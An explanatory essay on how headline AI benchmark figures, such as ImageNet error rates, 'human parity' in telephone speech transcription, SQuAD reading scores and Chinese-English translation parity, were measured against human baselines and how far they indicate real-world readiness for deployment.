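# How headline accuracy figures shaped beliefs about AI readiness for deployment

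## What a headline accuracy figure reports and what deployment requires

A headline accuracy figure is the single score or error rate that a company or laboratory uses to announce an AI result and that other people remember. Since 2014, researchers have repeatedly reported figures that put AI systems level with or ahead of people at recognizing images, transcribing speech and handling written language. Hospitals, online platforms and governments have had to judge, partly from such figures, whether the systems were ready for real work.

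Error rates in speech transcription can be much higher in use than in the test behind a headline figure. In October 2016 Microsoft announced a system that transcribed telephone conversations about as well as professionals did, with errors on 5.9% of words. "We've reached human parity," said its chief speech scientist. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of commercial transcription services from five large companies, including Microsoft, on recorded interviews. The services made 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers.

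Both results can be right. The 2016 figure came from a research system tested on recordings of strangers discussing an assigned topic by phone, while the 2020 figures came from commercial products tested on interviews that linguists had recorded in five American cities and towns. But someone who knew only the 2016 figure would have underestimated the 2020 error rates, even for the white speakers, whose rate was about three times the headline figure.

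### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The items may be photographs with the objects in them named, recordings with transcripts, or exam questions with an answer key. Nobody has to certify a benchmark. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how one team picks a dataset, often because it is convenient, the team's paper does well, and later teams then have to use the same dataset to show that they have done better.

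Developers adjust these systems on training data until their answers match the right ones. A system can get very good at this by memorizing, so developers hold back other examples, the test set, and score the system on those. Orr and Kang trace the practice to the early 1960s, when Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards and shared them with other laboratories. Bledsoe trained his program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the remaining ten, probably the first documented split of this kind. From the result he could estimate how well the program would read new handwriting, provided that it came from similar people and through the same scanner.

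An early test in character recognition showed that accuracy on one set of data may not carry over to another. Bledsoe and Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy for a method of reading hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky repeated the method on their own data, which was stored on punch cards, its accuracy was 19.6%.

Accuracy ordinarily means the share of items a system gets right. A system that answers 870 of 1,000 items correctly has an accuracy of 87% and an error rate of 13%. Image recognition has often used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which is the share of pictures for which the correct label is not among the system's five guesses. ImageNet, the leading image benchmark of the 2010s, has separate labels for breeds as similar as the Blenheim spaniel and the Welsh springer. If a program shown a Blenheim spaniel ranks the springer first and the correct breed fourth,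 it has made no top-5 error, but a user who sees only the first guess gets the wrong answer.

Speech needs another rule, because a transcript can go wrong by having too many words or too few. Word error rate (WER) is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the system replaced with others (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions), and N the number of words actually spoken. A scoring program lines up the two texts in the way that needs the fewest corrections and counts them. Suppose a receptionist leaves a ten-word message:

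- Spoken: the nurse will call you back before noon on Friday
- Transcript: the nurse won't call you right back before noon Friday

The system substituted "won't" for "will", inserted "right" and deleted "on", which is three errors over ten spoken words, or a word error rate (WER) of 30%. Each error adds ten points, even though "won't" reverses the message and the missing "on" does no harm. A system that fixed only "right" and "on" would cut the WER to 10% but misinform the patient just as badly.

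WER can also exceed 100%, because inserted words count as errors but don't add to the number of words spoken. If someone answers "yes" and the transcript reads "yes it is so", the WER is 300%. Subtracting WER from 100 therefore doesn't give a valid accuracy figure.

The linguist Mark Liberman responded on the day of Microsoft's announcement in a Language Log post, *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016). He called the result an important milestone and suggested that it might be time to look beyond the overall word error rate, because some errors have worse consequences than others.

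### Human baselines and human parity

A human baseline is the score that particular people obtained on a benchmark under particular conditions, and it depends on how carefully they work. Microsoft reported in 2017 that when other researchers put the telephone recordings through a more elaborate process with several transcribers, the human error rate was 5.1% instead of 5.9%.

A reader of Liberman's post asked who could have made a perfect transcript to count mistakes against if professionals get nearly 6% of words wrong. Another reader guessed that several people transcribe independently and the majority version is used wherever they disagree. Whatever the procedure, WER measures disagreement with a reference transcript that other people prepared, and some of that disagreement may come from errors in the reference.

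A claim of human parity means that a system's total score on a benchmark equals or beats the human baseline. A human and a machine transcriber can reach the same total while making different kinds of errors. One reader suspected this, writing that people's errors tend to keep the gist while a machine's are often bizarre. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind the announcement, compared the two sets of errors and found them much alike, apart from hesitations such as "um" and acknowledgments such as "uh-huh". That finding covers only the recordings tested, and parity on one benchmark does not guarantee parity on another.

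### Where single-score comparison came from

AI researchers began comparing systems by a single number after their field lost its funders' trust. In the 1960s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) gave AI laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. Orr and Kang recount that the results fell far short of the promises and that the money dried up in the 1970s. Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, restarted funding in the mid-1980s by putting evaluation at the center of the program. According to *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019), no other kind of program could have won funding at the time, at least in America.

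This arrangement is now called the common task framework. Competing teams work on the same precisely defined task with the same training data. A referee keeps the test data hidden, runs or scores every entry by the same rule, and reports the results. DARPA's referee was the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory that became the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 1988. Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* set out the rules for the June 1988 round, which used the same selection of recorded speech to test systems that had learned a given speaker's voice and systems meant for any speaker. In the early tasks, people read aloud from a restricted vocabulary. Xiong and colleagues recount how the tasks then became harder, moving from newspaper text read aloud to broadcast news and then to telephone conversation.

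For researchers this worked very well. A team could no longer make its method look better by choosing its own data, and an official with no technical training could see whether the funding was producing progress. Some engineers hated it (one compared it to "being in first grade again"), but laboratories were soon scoring their own systems every hour on data they had set aside, and a few joined the tests without any DARPA money. In the mid-1990s, Hirschman and Thompson reported in *Overview of Evaluation in Speech and Natural Language Processing* that the word error rate in speech recognition had halved every two years for six years, to an eighth of its earlier level. Products lagged behind. Lippmann (1997) described dramatic advances in the technology but added that commercial recognizers had succeeded only in a few constrained areas.

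An essay by Moritz Hardt for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems distinguishes the ranking of systems from their absolute scores, which helps explain why benchmarks can reliably drive progress yet be a poor guide to use. Rankings on ImageNet hold up remarkably well on other datasets. Researchers built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web material and matched it to ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main systems of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the systems finished in the same order. Their accuracies do not carry over in this way, even between datasets that look alike. A researcher can therefore learn a lot from a benchmark about which of two designs is better, but the headline figure is an absolute score, so a buyer learns much less from it about how many mistakes to expect next month.

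Hardt adds that even rankings have become less stable for language models. Benchmarks for these models combine many tasks into one table, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top.

### What a deployment decision needs

Hirschman and Thompson had already distinguished performance evaluation from adequacy evaluation. Performance evaluation compares like with like, and they considered it useful to developers and managers of research programs. Adequacy evaluation determines whether a system is fit for a purpose: "will it do what is required, how well, at what cost". They noted that the big common tests had all been performance evaluations, partly because DARPA was paying for technology rather than applications, and that methods for judging adequacy were hard to apply and not widely accepted.

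Readiness for deployment, which here follows their idea of adequacy, means evidence that a system does a stated job well enough for the people and conditions it will encounter, and that the consequences of its errors are acceptable. A benchmark score can be part of that evidence, but the rest has to come from knowledge of the job.

An accuracy figure may correctly measure performance on a task that differs from the one deployment requires. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD-by-mail rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. A team did so in 2009 and Netflix paid the prize, but it never used the winning system. The system consisted of 104 algorithms, and the company's engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of deploying it. By then, as Orr and Kang point out, Netflix had also moved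 into streaming, where it could track what people played, paused and abandoned, and predicting star ratings mattered less.

An average over a test set reflects the mix of people in that set, so a system can perform badly for a group without noticeably changing the average if the group is small or absent. Beaver (2022), in *Is AI at Human Parity Yet?*, concluded that speech recognition had not reached human parity in the applications that relied on it, especially for non-native speakers. Microsoft's 2016 announcement had already listed some of the remaining work, including handling background noise, conversations among several people, and voices that varied in age, accent or ability.

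Conditions of use can matter as much as who is speaking. The telephone benchmark records each speaker on a separate channel, so a system doesn't have to work out who is talking. A nurse's recorder on a kitchen table picks up everyone at once. *Decoding disparities*, a December 2024 study of home nursing visits, tested four transcription systems on such recordings, and the best averaged a WER of 59%. Its median was 39%, because a minority of very bad transcripts raised the average. The same system had a WER of 86% on utterances of fewer than five words and 37% on those of more than eleven, mainly because it attributed short remarks to the wrong person even when it got the words right. These results are for 2024 systems in one difficult setting, and newer systems may do better, but they show that much of the error can come from identifying speakers, which the telephone benchmark doesn't test.

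The decision to deploy a system also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A system that screens X-rays can miss a tumor or raise a false alarm, and one that screens posts can leave up a threat or take down a joke. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other when they set the threshold at which the system reacts, a tradeoff that Church and Hestness describe as familiar from radar in the Second World War. Two systems with equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to the same hospital. The hospital can't determine from any score which errors it should prefer, because that depends on what happens to its patients.

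The harm an error does also depends on whether someone corrects it. A mediocre system may save hours if a typist checks every transcript against the recording, but even a much better one may do damage if its text goes straight into a medical record. In the 2016 comparison, a second professional listened to the recording and corrected the first one's work, and buyers of automatic transcription may not think to replace that safeguard. When the speaker is the only check, the people whose speech the system recognizes least well have the most to correct. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, studied African American users of voice technology and found that they had trouble getting it to do what they wanted and that its failures made them feel like outsiders.

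### Calibration error

Calibration error is the gap between the readiness people infer from a headline accuracy figure and the readiness later observed, which may be higher or lower. (In machine learning, "calibration" usually refers instead to the probabilities a model attaches to its own answers.) For example, an archivist in 2019 who had read about the 5.9% might have budgeted for six corrections per 100 words. On interviews like those Koenecke and colleagues used, the archive would have needed between 19 and 35, depending on the speaker.

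People can also underestimate readiness. A clinic does so when it turns down a tool that would have caught diseases its doctors miss, and its patients are harmed without ever learning of the mistake. Experts can be too pessimistic as well. Commenting on Liberman's post, the linguist Geoffrey Pullum recalled that in the 1980s he had expected automatic transcription of connected speech to take forty or fifty years, and said he would have bet against seeing it. He was wrong about what machines could do on a test, which is not enough to show readiness, but a manager who shared his view would have had no reason to try a transcription system.

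Measuring a calibration error requires knowing what people expected of a system in a given job and how the system then did in that job. Records of the two seldom come from the same source. Researchers who remeasure a human baseline can find out whether the original comparison was fair, but not who believed it. Press releases, news reports and government papers preserve what companies claimed and what officials wrote, but do not prove that readers were persuaded. Experiments measure belief more directly, because the experimenter can show people an accuracy figure and record what they infer from it, but the setting is artificial. Forecasts and surveys are tied to a date, so anyone can check them once it has passed, as long as the question was about use and not only about the next test score.

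Theoretical work can show that a useful system and a harmful one can have the same accuracy, but only evidence from the field, such as audits, clinical trials and operating records, shows how ready a system was. That evidence is biased because it comes mostly from systems that somebody chose to try. Auditors can count the failures of a system that people trusted too much, but a good system that nobody adopted leaves hardly any records, so errors of undue caution are easy to undercount.

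## How the human baselines for images and speech were measured

The human baseline for images came from one person, who labeled 1,500 photographs. The baseline for telephone speech came from a commercial transcription service, which transcribed the test recordings as part of its ordinary weekly work. Other researchers later measured human performance on both tests more carefully, and both times people did better than machines that had supposedly caught up with them.

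### The ImageNet task

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes ImageNet as a collection of more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories. From 2010, an annual contest used 1,000 of those categories. Teams trained their systems on about 1.2 million labeled pictures, and a server scored the entries on 100,000 others whose labels the organizers did not publish. The 1,000 categories are an odd mixture that includes 118 breeds of dog, five kinds of turtle and 590 classes of inanimate object, such as letter openers and spotlights.

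Each ImageNet picture has one official label, even if it shows a desk with a laptop, a mouse and a mug on it. According to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), the ImageNet team searched the internet for pictures of a quill, say, and then asked people whether each picture showed one. Someone who sees only that question may say yes to a feather boa, and at least one feather boa was labeled a quill in the test. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly a third of pictures with several objects, the official label did not name the object that people considered the main one.

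The contest allowed five guesses per picture partly to make up for this. A system that listed the desk, the laptop and the mouse would probably include the official answer. But *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) points out that five guesses also make some hard distinctions trivial, because a system that recognizes a turtle can list all five turtle categories and be sure to include the right one.

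### One annotator and the figure of 5.1%

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the contest's organizers measured human performance. They built a web page that showed a test picture beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each, and asked the user to click on five categories. Untrained people found this extremely difficult, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the organizers used two "expert annotators", whose expertise came from practicing the task. The first practiced on 500 pictures, labeled 1,500 from the test set and had a top-5 error of 5.1%. The second practiced on 100, labeled 258 and had an error of 12.0%. Nearly half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not considering the correct category.

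People with no practice do worse still. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task with no time limit, and their top-5 error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. "Human performance" on ImageNet could therefore have meant an error rate of 5%, 12% or 19%, depending on who was tested and how long they had practiced. The 5% figure became famous, and it was the hardest of the three for a model to beat.

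The ImageNet organizers originally used the annotator's 5.1% error rate to show that a person was still ahead. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 contest, had an error rate of 6.8% on the same 1,500 pictures. Of the annotator's roughly 76 errors, 28 came from confusing similar species or breeds and 18 from not knowing that a label existed. GoogLeNet confused similar species or breeds only seven times, but it missed 22 objects because they were small or thin, a mistake the annotator never made, and 13 of its errors were on pictures altered with a photo filter. Much of the 5.1% therefore reflects how well a person can learn dog breeds and a long list of labels in a short time.

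### Microsoft's 4.94%

In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the full test set by combining six networks. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) calls this, to its authors' knowledge, the first published case of a machine surpassing humans on the ImageNet challenge. The year before, Facebook researchers had compared their DeepFace system with humans at face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In their paper's title, they claimed only to be "closing the gap" to human-level performance.

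The machine's lead over the annotator was 0.16 points. To see how much that means, treat the 1,500 pictures as a random sample. The standard error of the human figure is

√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0057

and 1.96 standard errors give a 95% margin of about 1.1 points either way. The same annotator, given other pictures from the test, could easily have scored anywhere from 4.0% to 6.2%. Microsoft's figure has a much smaller margin, about 0.13 points, because it comes from 100,000 pictures, but it falls well inside the annotator's range. On 1,500 pictures a lead of 0.16 points amounts to two or three pictures. Russakovsky and colleagues had judged that about five of the 1,500 carried a wrong label.

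That calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of pictures, not for the choice of person, which the second annotator's 12.0% error suggests was a larger source of variation. The February 2015 result therefore showed that the machine and the one annotator were about level on this test, not that the machine was better than that annotator, let alone better than people in general. Machines soon took a real lead by the test's own standard, with a winning error of 3.57% later that year, below the annotator's whole range, and 2.25% by 2017.

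He and colleagues were careful about the broader claim. They wrote that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and noted that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people find trivial. (What newspapers and officials made of the figure is a separate matter, for a later section.)

### New pictures and new labels

A system could do well on ImageNet because it recognized objects well, or because researchers had spent years tuning systems to one set of pictures. To test this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new set of 10,000 pictures for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same photo-sharing site, upload period and instructions to the crowd workers who checked the pictures.

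Every system did worse on the new pictures. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best system's top-1 accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, and its top-5 error rose from 4% to 10%, equivalent to losing about five years of progress.

Tuning to the old test turned out to be an unlikely explanation. If it were the cause, the newest systems should have lost the most, since their designers had had the longest time to adapt to the test. Instead the results followed a line:

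new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A system that scored 70% on the old pictures would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would score about 68.6%, so a gain of 10 points on the old test corresponded to about 11 on the new one. The ranking of systems hardly changed, as in the ImageNot experiment that Hardt describes. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and found that they could restore the old accuracies almost exactly by picking only the easiest candidates.

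Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to how Recht's team had matched difficulty. The team had matched pictures by the share of crowd workers who agreed that a picture showed the named class. Those shares are noisy estimates, so pictures chosen for a high share tend to be less clear than they seem. After Engstrom's team corrected for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The systems therefore look less brittle than the raw drop suggested. The result also means that a difference in picture selection too subtle for a careful team to notice lowered accuracy by about eight points, fifty times Microsoft's lead over the annotator.

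Beyer and colleagues relabeled the existing pictures. They collected suggested labels from a varied group of image-recognition systems. For the 24,889 of 50,000 pictures where these suggestions disagreed with the official label, five people judged whether each suggested label applied. A picture could now have several correct labels or none, and a system's first guess counted as right if it matched any of them. By this measure, the original ImageNet labels were only 90.0% correct, slightly below the 90.5% scored by the two best systems of the time.

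The relabeling also showed that some of the systems' recent progress was illusory. A one-point gain on the old labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the systems, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. Pictures labeled "desktop computer" show why. Most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a system that named one of the correct objects at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two leading systems matched it 71% of the time because they had learned which of several right answers the labeling procedure tended to produce, which is not useful outside the test.

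The new labels are also biased. People judged only labels suggested by a system or taken from the old key, so the new key could not include a correct answer that was missing from both. A person taking the test might well give such an answer.

### Five trained people take the test

Unlike either of these studies, Shankar and colleagues tested people on the 1,000-class task, in an experiment that took more than a year. Three of the researchers first reviewed 182,597 different predictions by 72 systems on about 40,000 pictures and marked each prediction as right or wrong, so that a picture could have several correct labels. Five labelers then trained for two months on other pictures. They practiced on terriers, monkeys and stingrays, consulted a dog-show judge and wrote a 400-page labeling guide. Each then labeled 2,000 pictures, half from the old ImageNet set and half from Recht's new one,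 giving one answer per picture.

| Accuracy with several correct labels allowed (%) | All classes, old pictures | All classes, new pictures | Objects only, old pictures | Objects only, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a widely used system | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Best system in 2020 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Five people, lowest to highest | 91.9–97.3 | 91.1–96.7 | 97.0–99.1 | 96.7–99.8 |

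All five people scored 3 to 9 points higher than the systems of early 2015. The claim from that period that systems had superhuman accuracy is therefore wrong when the scoring rule is fairer and the people are better prepared. By 2020 the best system scored within the human range on the old pictures, but still below the best labeler.

The results by class are more informative than the totals. On inanimate objects, even the least accurate person beat the best system. People made most of their errors on animals, and of the ten pictures that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Of the 27 pictures that all 72 systems got wrong, 19 were labeled as objects, such as a cup or a nail. Because 118 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, the overall score favors the systems, and a different choice of classes would have changed the date when they matched people.

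People's scores on the old and new sets of pictures differed by less than one point, while the systems lost 5 to 8 points even when more than one label counted as correct. This suggests that the new pictures were not much harder for people.

The experiment has obvious weaknesses. All five labelers co-wrote the paper, and three of them had seen the test pictures and their labels while preparing the answer key. Those three then stayed away from the data for six months. Memory probably doesn't explain the result, because the two who had never seen the data scored 95.7% and 97.3%, both above the best system. The group also judged afterward whether its own new answers were correct, though it hid each person's answers from that person and mixed in answers from machines. A more basic limit is that the five labelers had months of preparation and 100 example pictures per class, so their scores show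 what humans can achieve on ImageNet but give little indication of how an ordinary person would do.

### Strangers, relatives and a transcription service

Microsoft claimed human parity in speech recognition on two sets of telephone calls, and the claim was weaker for the less famous set. Both sets come from a 2000 evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic. In CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, with more interruptions and changes of subject, and sometimes with a second person on the same end of the line. Each set has 40 speakers or conversation sides and a little over 21,000 words.

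Before 2016, researchers usually gave the human error rate on conversational telephone speech as 4%. The figure goes back to a "personal communication" that Lippmann cited in 1997, without data that anyone could check. Xiong and colleagues wanted to measure human error on the actual test recordings. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of speech a week to a transcription company, and one week the researchers added the test recordings to the batch without comment. The company's error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. The revised version of their paper, from February 2017, reports error rates of 5.8% and 11.0% for their system.

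The 0.1-point difference on Switchboard is about 21 words. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, later confirmed that neither difference was statistically significant. "Parity" was therefore a fair description of the totals, but the earlier paper's phrase "exceed human performance" was not.

The conditions of the comparison helped the human transcribers in some ways and hurt them in others. They heard short segments of one speaker at a time, without the other half of the conversation, which made voices easier to separate but removed context that people could have used and the system could not. The researchers also adjusted the human transcripts by trial and error to fit the scoring conventions, which Stolcke and Droppo call a kind of cheating on the humans' behalf. Ordinary paid work is a sensible baseline for a company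 deciding whether to replace its usual transcription service, but a poor measure of how well people can understand a phone call.

### IBM measures again

Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM suspected that the 5.9% human error rate was too high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they hired the transcription company Appen, which chose transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcripts. Three people transcribed everything independently, and a fourth, more senior transcriber checked their work. The first pass took 12 to 14 hours for each hour of speech.

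| Word error rate (%) | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcription service | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Microsoft's system, February 2017 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

The extra care lowered the human error rate modestly on Switchboard, and IBM's team expected machines to match the new figure. On CallHome it lowered the rate by 40%, and the team called parity there "a distant dream". Even IBM's least accurate transcriber made errors on only 8.7% of CallHome words before anyone checked the work, well below either system's error rate.

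Much of the gap between the two human figures for CallHome comes from words that Microsoft's transcribers left out. They dropped "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber dropped them 20 and 18 times. Xiong and colleagues had suggested that professionals under pressure to produce may skip words they aren't sure of. Stolcke and Droppo add that IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation, which helps with unfamiliar names and ways of talking. They also object that IBM chose which transcriber to report by lowest error on the test itself, which makes human accuracy look slightly better. This objection matters somewhat on Switchboard, where the error rates of IBM's three transcribers were within half a point of each other. It doesn't support the CallHome claim, since all three had error rates more than three points lower than Microsoft's system.

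Stolcke and Droppo also point out that the lowest achievable human error rate is unknown. More transcribers, or transcribers who could confer, would presumably make even fewer errors. When the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes these recordings, compared transcripts of similar calls, careful transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. Human error on telephone speech can therefore more than double depending on how carefully people transcribe.

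In August 2017 Microsoft reported that a new system had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best human transcriber. The abstract of *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives no figure for CallHome.

### Familiar voices and similar mistakes

IBM's team also noticed a flaw in the Switchboard test. Of its 40 speakers, 36 also appear in the standard training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. A system might do well because it has learned those voices, an advantage it would not have with a new caller.

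Stolcke and Droppo checked whether Microsoft's system did better on speakers it had heard in training. Its average error was 5.9% for those speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones. Human transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's voice, showed a similar gap, with 6.0% and 7.7%, so the four new speakers were apparently just harder to understand. This comparison makes a large effect from familiarity unlikely. With only four new speakers, though, it can't rule out a smaller one, which would have been enough to erase Microsoft's small lead over the transcribers.

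The same paper found that speakers who were hard for the machine to transcribe tended to be hard for people too (the correlation was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome). Both most often got short words wrong, such as "and", "it" and "was". Unlike the machine, people rarely confused hesitations such as "uh" with acknowledgments such as "uh-huh", probably because "uh" means that the speaker wants to go on and "uh-huh" means that the other person should.

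At a speech-technology conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors a correct transcript beside one made by a human and one made by a machine, both with errors marked, and asked which was the human's. Visitors chose correctly in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. The experiment was informal, and visitors saw only text, one utterance at a time. Still, the result counts against the suspicion that the machine matched the human error total by making quite different and more bizarre errors, at least on these recordings.

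These measurements support a narrower version of the 2016 claim. Microsoft's system was as accurate as an ordinary professional transcription service on calls between strangers, and a year later its successor matched a very careful transcriber on those calls. The 2016 system also matched the service on calls between friends and relatives, but the service had left out a lot of words in those transcripts.

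### The tests today

Researchers still use both tests. *Beyond Fresh Starts* (2026), a paper on voice agents, lists Switchboard and CallHome among the most common benchmarks for telephone conversation. The ImageNet contest retired its classification task in 2017, but Volkov, Kisel and colleagues report in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet remains the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, and that most researchers still compute it with the 2012 labels. Volkov's team relabeled the 50,000 pictures used for this and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, whereas Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated 0.3%. Part of the difference probably comes from stricter checking and from class definitions that Volkov's team revised as it worked.

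Bad labels can also make a system look worse than it is. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared scores on old and new labels for 625 of the classes. The best specialized classifier got about 90% on both. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024 that had no special training on ImageNet's labels, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, so the old labels had made the gap between it and the best classifier look nearly twice as large. When the team showed its annotators difficult pictures for which GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs, they accepted the model's answer about half the time, either in place of their own or in addition to it.

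Once people use the systems being tested to improve a benchmark's human answer key, the benchmark can no longer provide an independent human standard. But *Introduction to Computer Vision*, published in 2026, still gives the old error rate of about 5% for "a trained human" on ImageNet.

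## How the human baselines for language were measured

Language tests are harder to score than tests on pictures or phone calls, because two people who understand a text equally well will often answer a question about it, or translate it, in different words. Test designers have to decide how much of that difference counts as error. In several famous comparisons with machines, their decisions lowered the human score or hid the machine's mistakes.

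### SQuAD and the words people highlight

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a paragraph from Wikipedia. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers, who do small tasks online, to write more than 100,000 questions on 536 articles and highlight the answers. In a paragraph about rain, for example, a reader asked where water droplets collide with ice crystals should highlight "within a cloud".

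The test has two scores. Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to one in the answer key. F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the words in the answer that also appear in the key, and R is the share of the words in the key that appear in the answer. Someone who highlights only "cloud" gets nothing for exact match. The scoring ignores articles, so P is 1, R is 1/2 and F1 is 67%, for an answer that any teacher would accept.

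To get a human score, the researchers had at least two more crowd workers answer each test question. They treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and the others as the answer key. On version 1.1 of the test, people scored 82.3% on exact match and 91.2% on F1.

In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the first of those figures. *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, published on Alibaba's news site Alizila, gives 82.44% for the company's system and 82.304% for people. GeekWire reported 82.6% for Microsoft's. The test had 9,533 questions, so Alibaba's system led people by about 13 questions. Pranav Rajpurkar, who had led the work on SQuAD, congratulated the Alibaba team on Twitter and noted that people were still about 2.5 points ahead on F1. Machines did not pass the human F1 score until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*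 (2021).

Machines could beat humans more easily on exact match because that score depends heavily on where an answer starts and stops. A system could learn the usual answer style from more than 87,000 training examples, while the crowd workers got no feedback on their answers.

The scoring also favored machines, because a machine's answer counted as correct if it matched any of the three human answers, while a person's answer could match only the other two. *CoQA* (2018), which introduced a later test built around conversations, points out that this underestimates human performance. If three workers are asked what makes rain fall and highlight "gravity", "under gravity" and "falls under gravity", each scores zero on exact match, but a machine that gives any of those answers gets full marks.

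Some disagreements came from vague questions. Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) reproduces an example in which one worker gave the home of the Scottish Parliament as "Edinburgh" and two others gave "Scottish Parliament building", which lowered the human score. Full Fact also quotes the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who said that the human evaluation was meant to assess "the quality of the dataset, not the humans' abilities". The working conditions fit that purpose, as the researchers recommended answering five questions every two minutes and paid $9 an hour, or about six cents a question at that pace.

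SQuAD's makers agreed in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) that the human figure was probably too low, because it rested on a single person's answers. For SQuAD 2.0, in which about half the test questions have no answer in the paragraph, they collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority answer as the human one. People then scored 86.9% for exact match and 89.5% for F1.

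Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, measured how well people do on the original SQuAD test after some practice. The graduate students and postdocs on the team practiced on 500 questions, checked their answers against the key, and then answered about 1,000 more. Their F1 was 95.1%, four points above the crowd workers and equal to XLNet, the best system in the study. The comparison with XLNet is approximate because the researchers answered questions from SQuAD's public development set, while XLNet's score comes from the hidden test set. The result suggests that machines matched practiced readers in about 2019, rather than beating them in 2018.

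A different method can also lower the human score. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced another reading test, measured human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7%, nearly ten points below SQuAD's own figure at the time. Few readers of a headline could have known any of this, and even a specialist summary, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, wrongly describes the human test as multiple choice, although SQuAD offers no choices.

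### Parity in translation

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, define parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people give to human and machine translations. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence and one translation at a time and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The sentences came from the 2017 test for the annual contest held by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). The team warned that parity did not mean error-free translation and did not automatically extend to other languages or subjects.

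Defining parity as the absence of a significant difference makes it easier to reach with a weak test. A study may find no significant difference because the translations are equally good, or because its raters are too inconsistent or see too little to notice a difference.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) first tested whether raters' expertise affected how they compared Microsoft's machine translations with human ones. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked translations of 299 sentences, with the neighboring source sentences in view. The professionals rated the human translations significantly higher. The researchers also leaned toward the human translations, but by a smaller and statistically insignificant margin, and they agreed with one another less than the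 professionals did.

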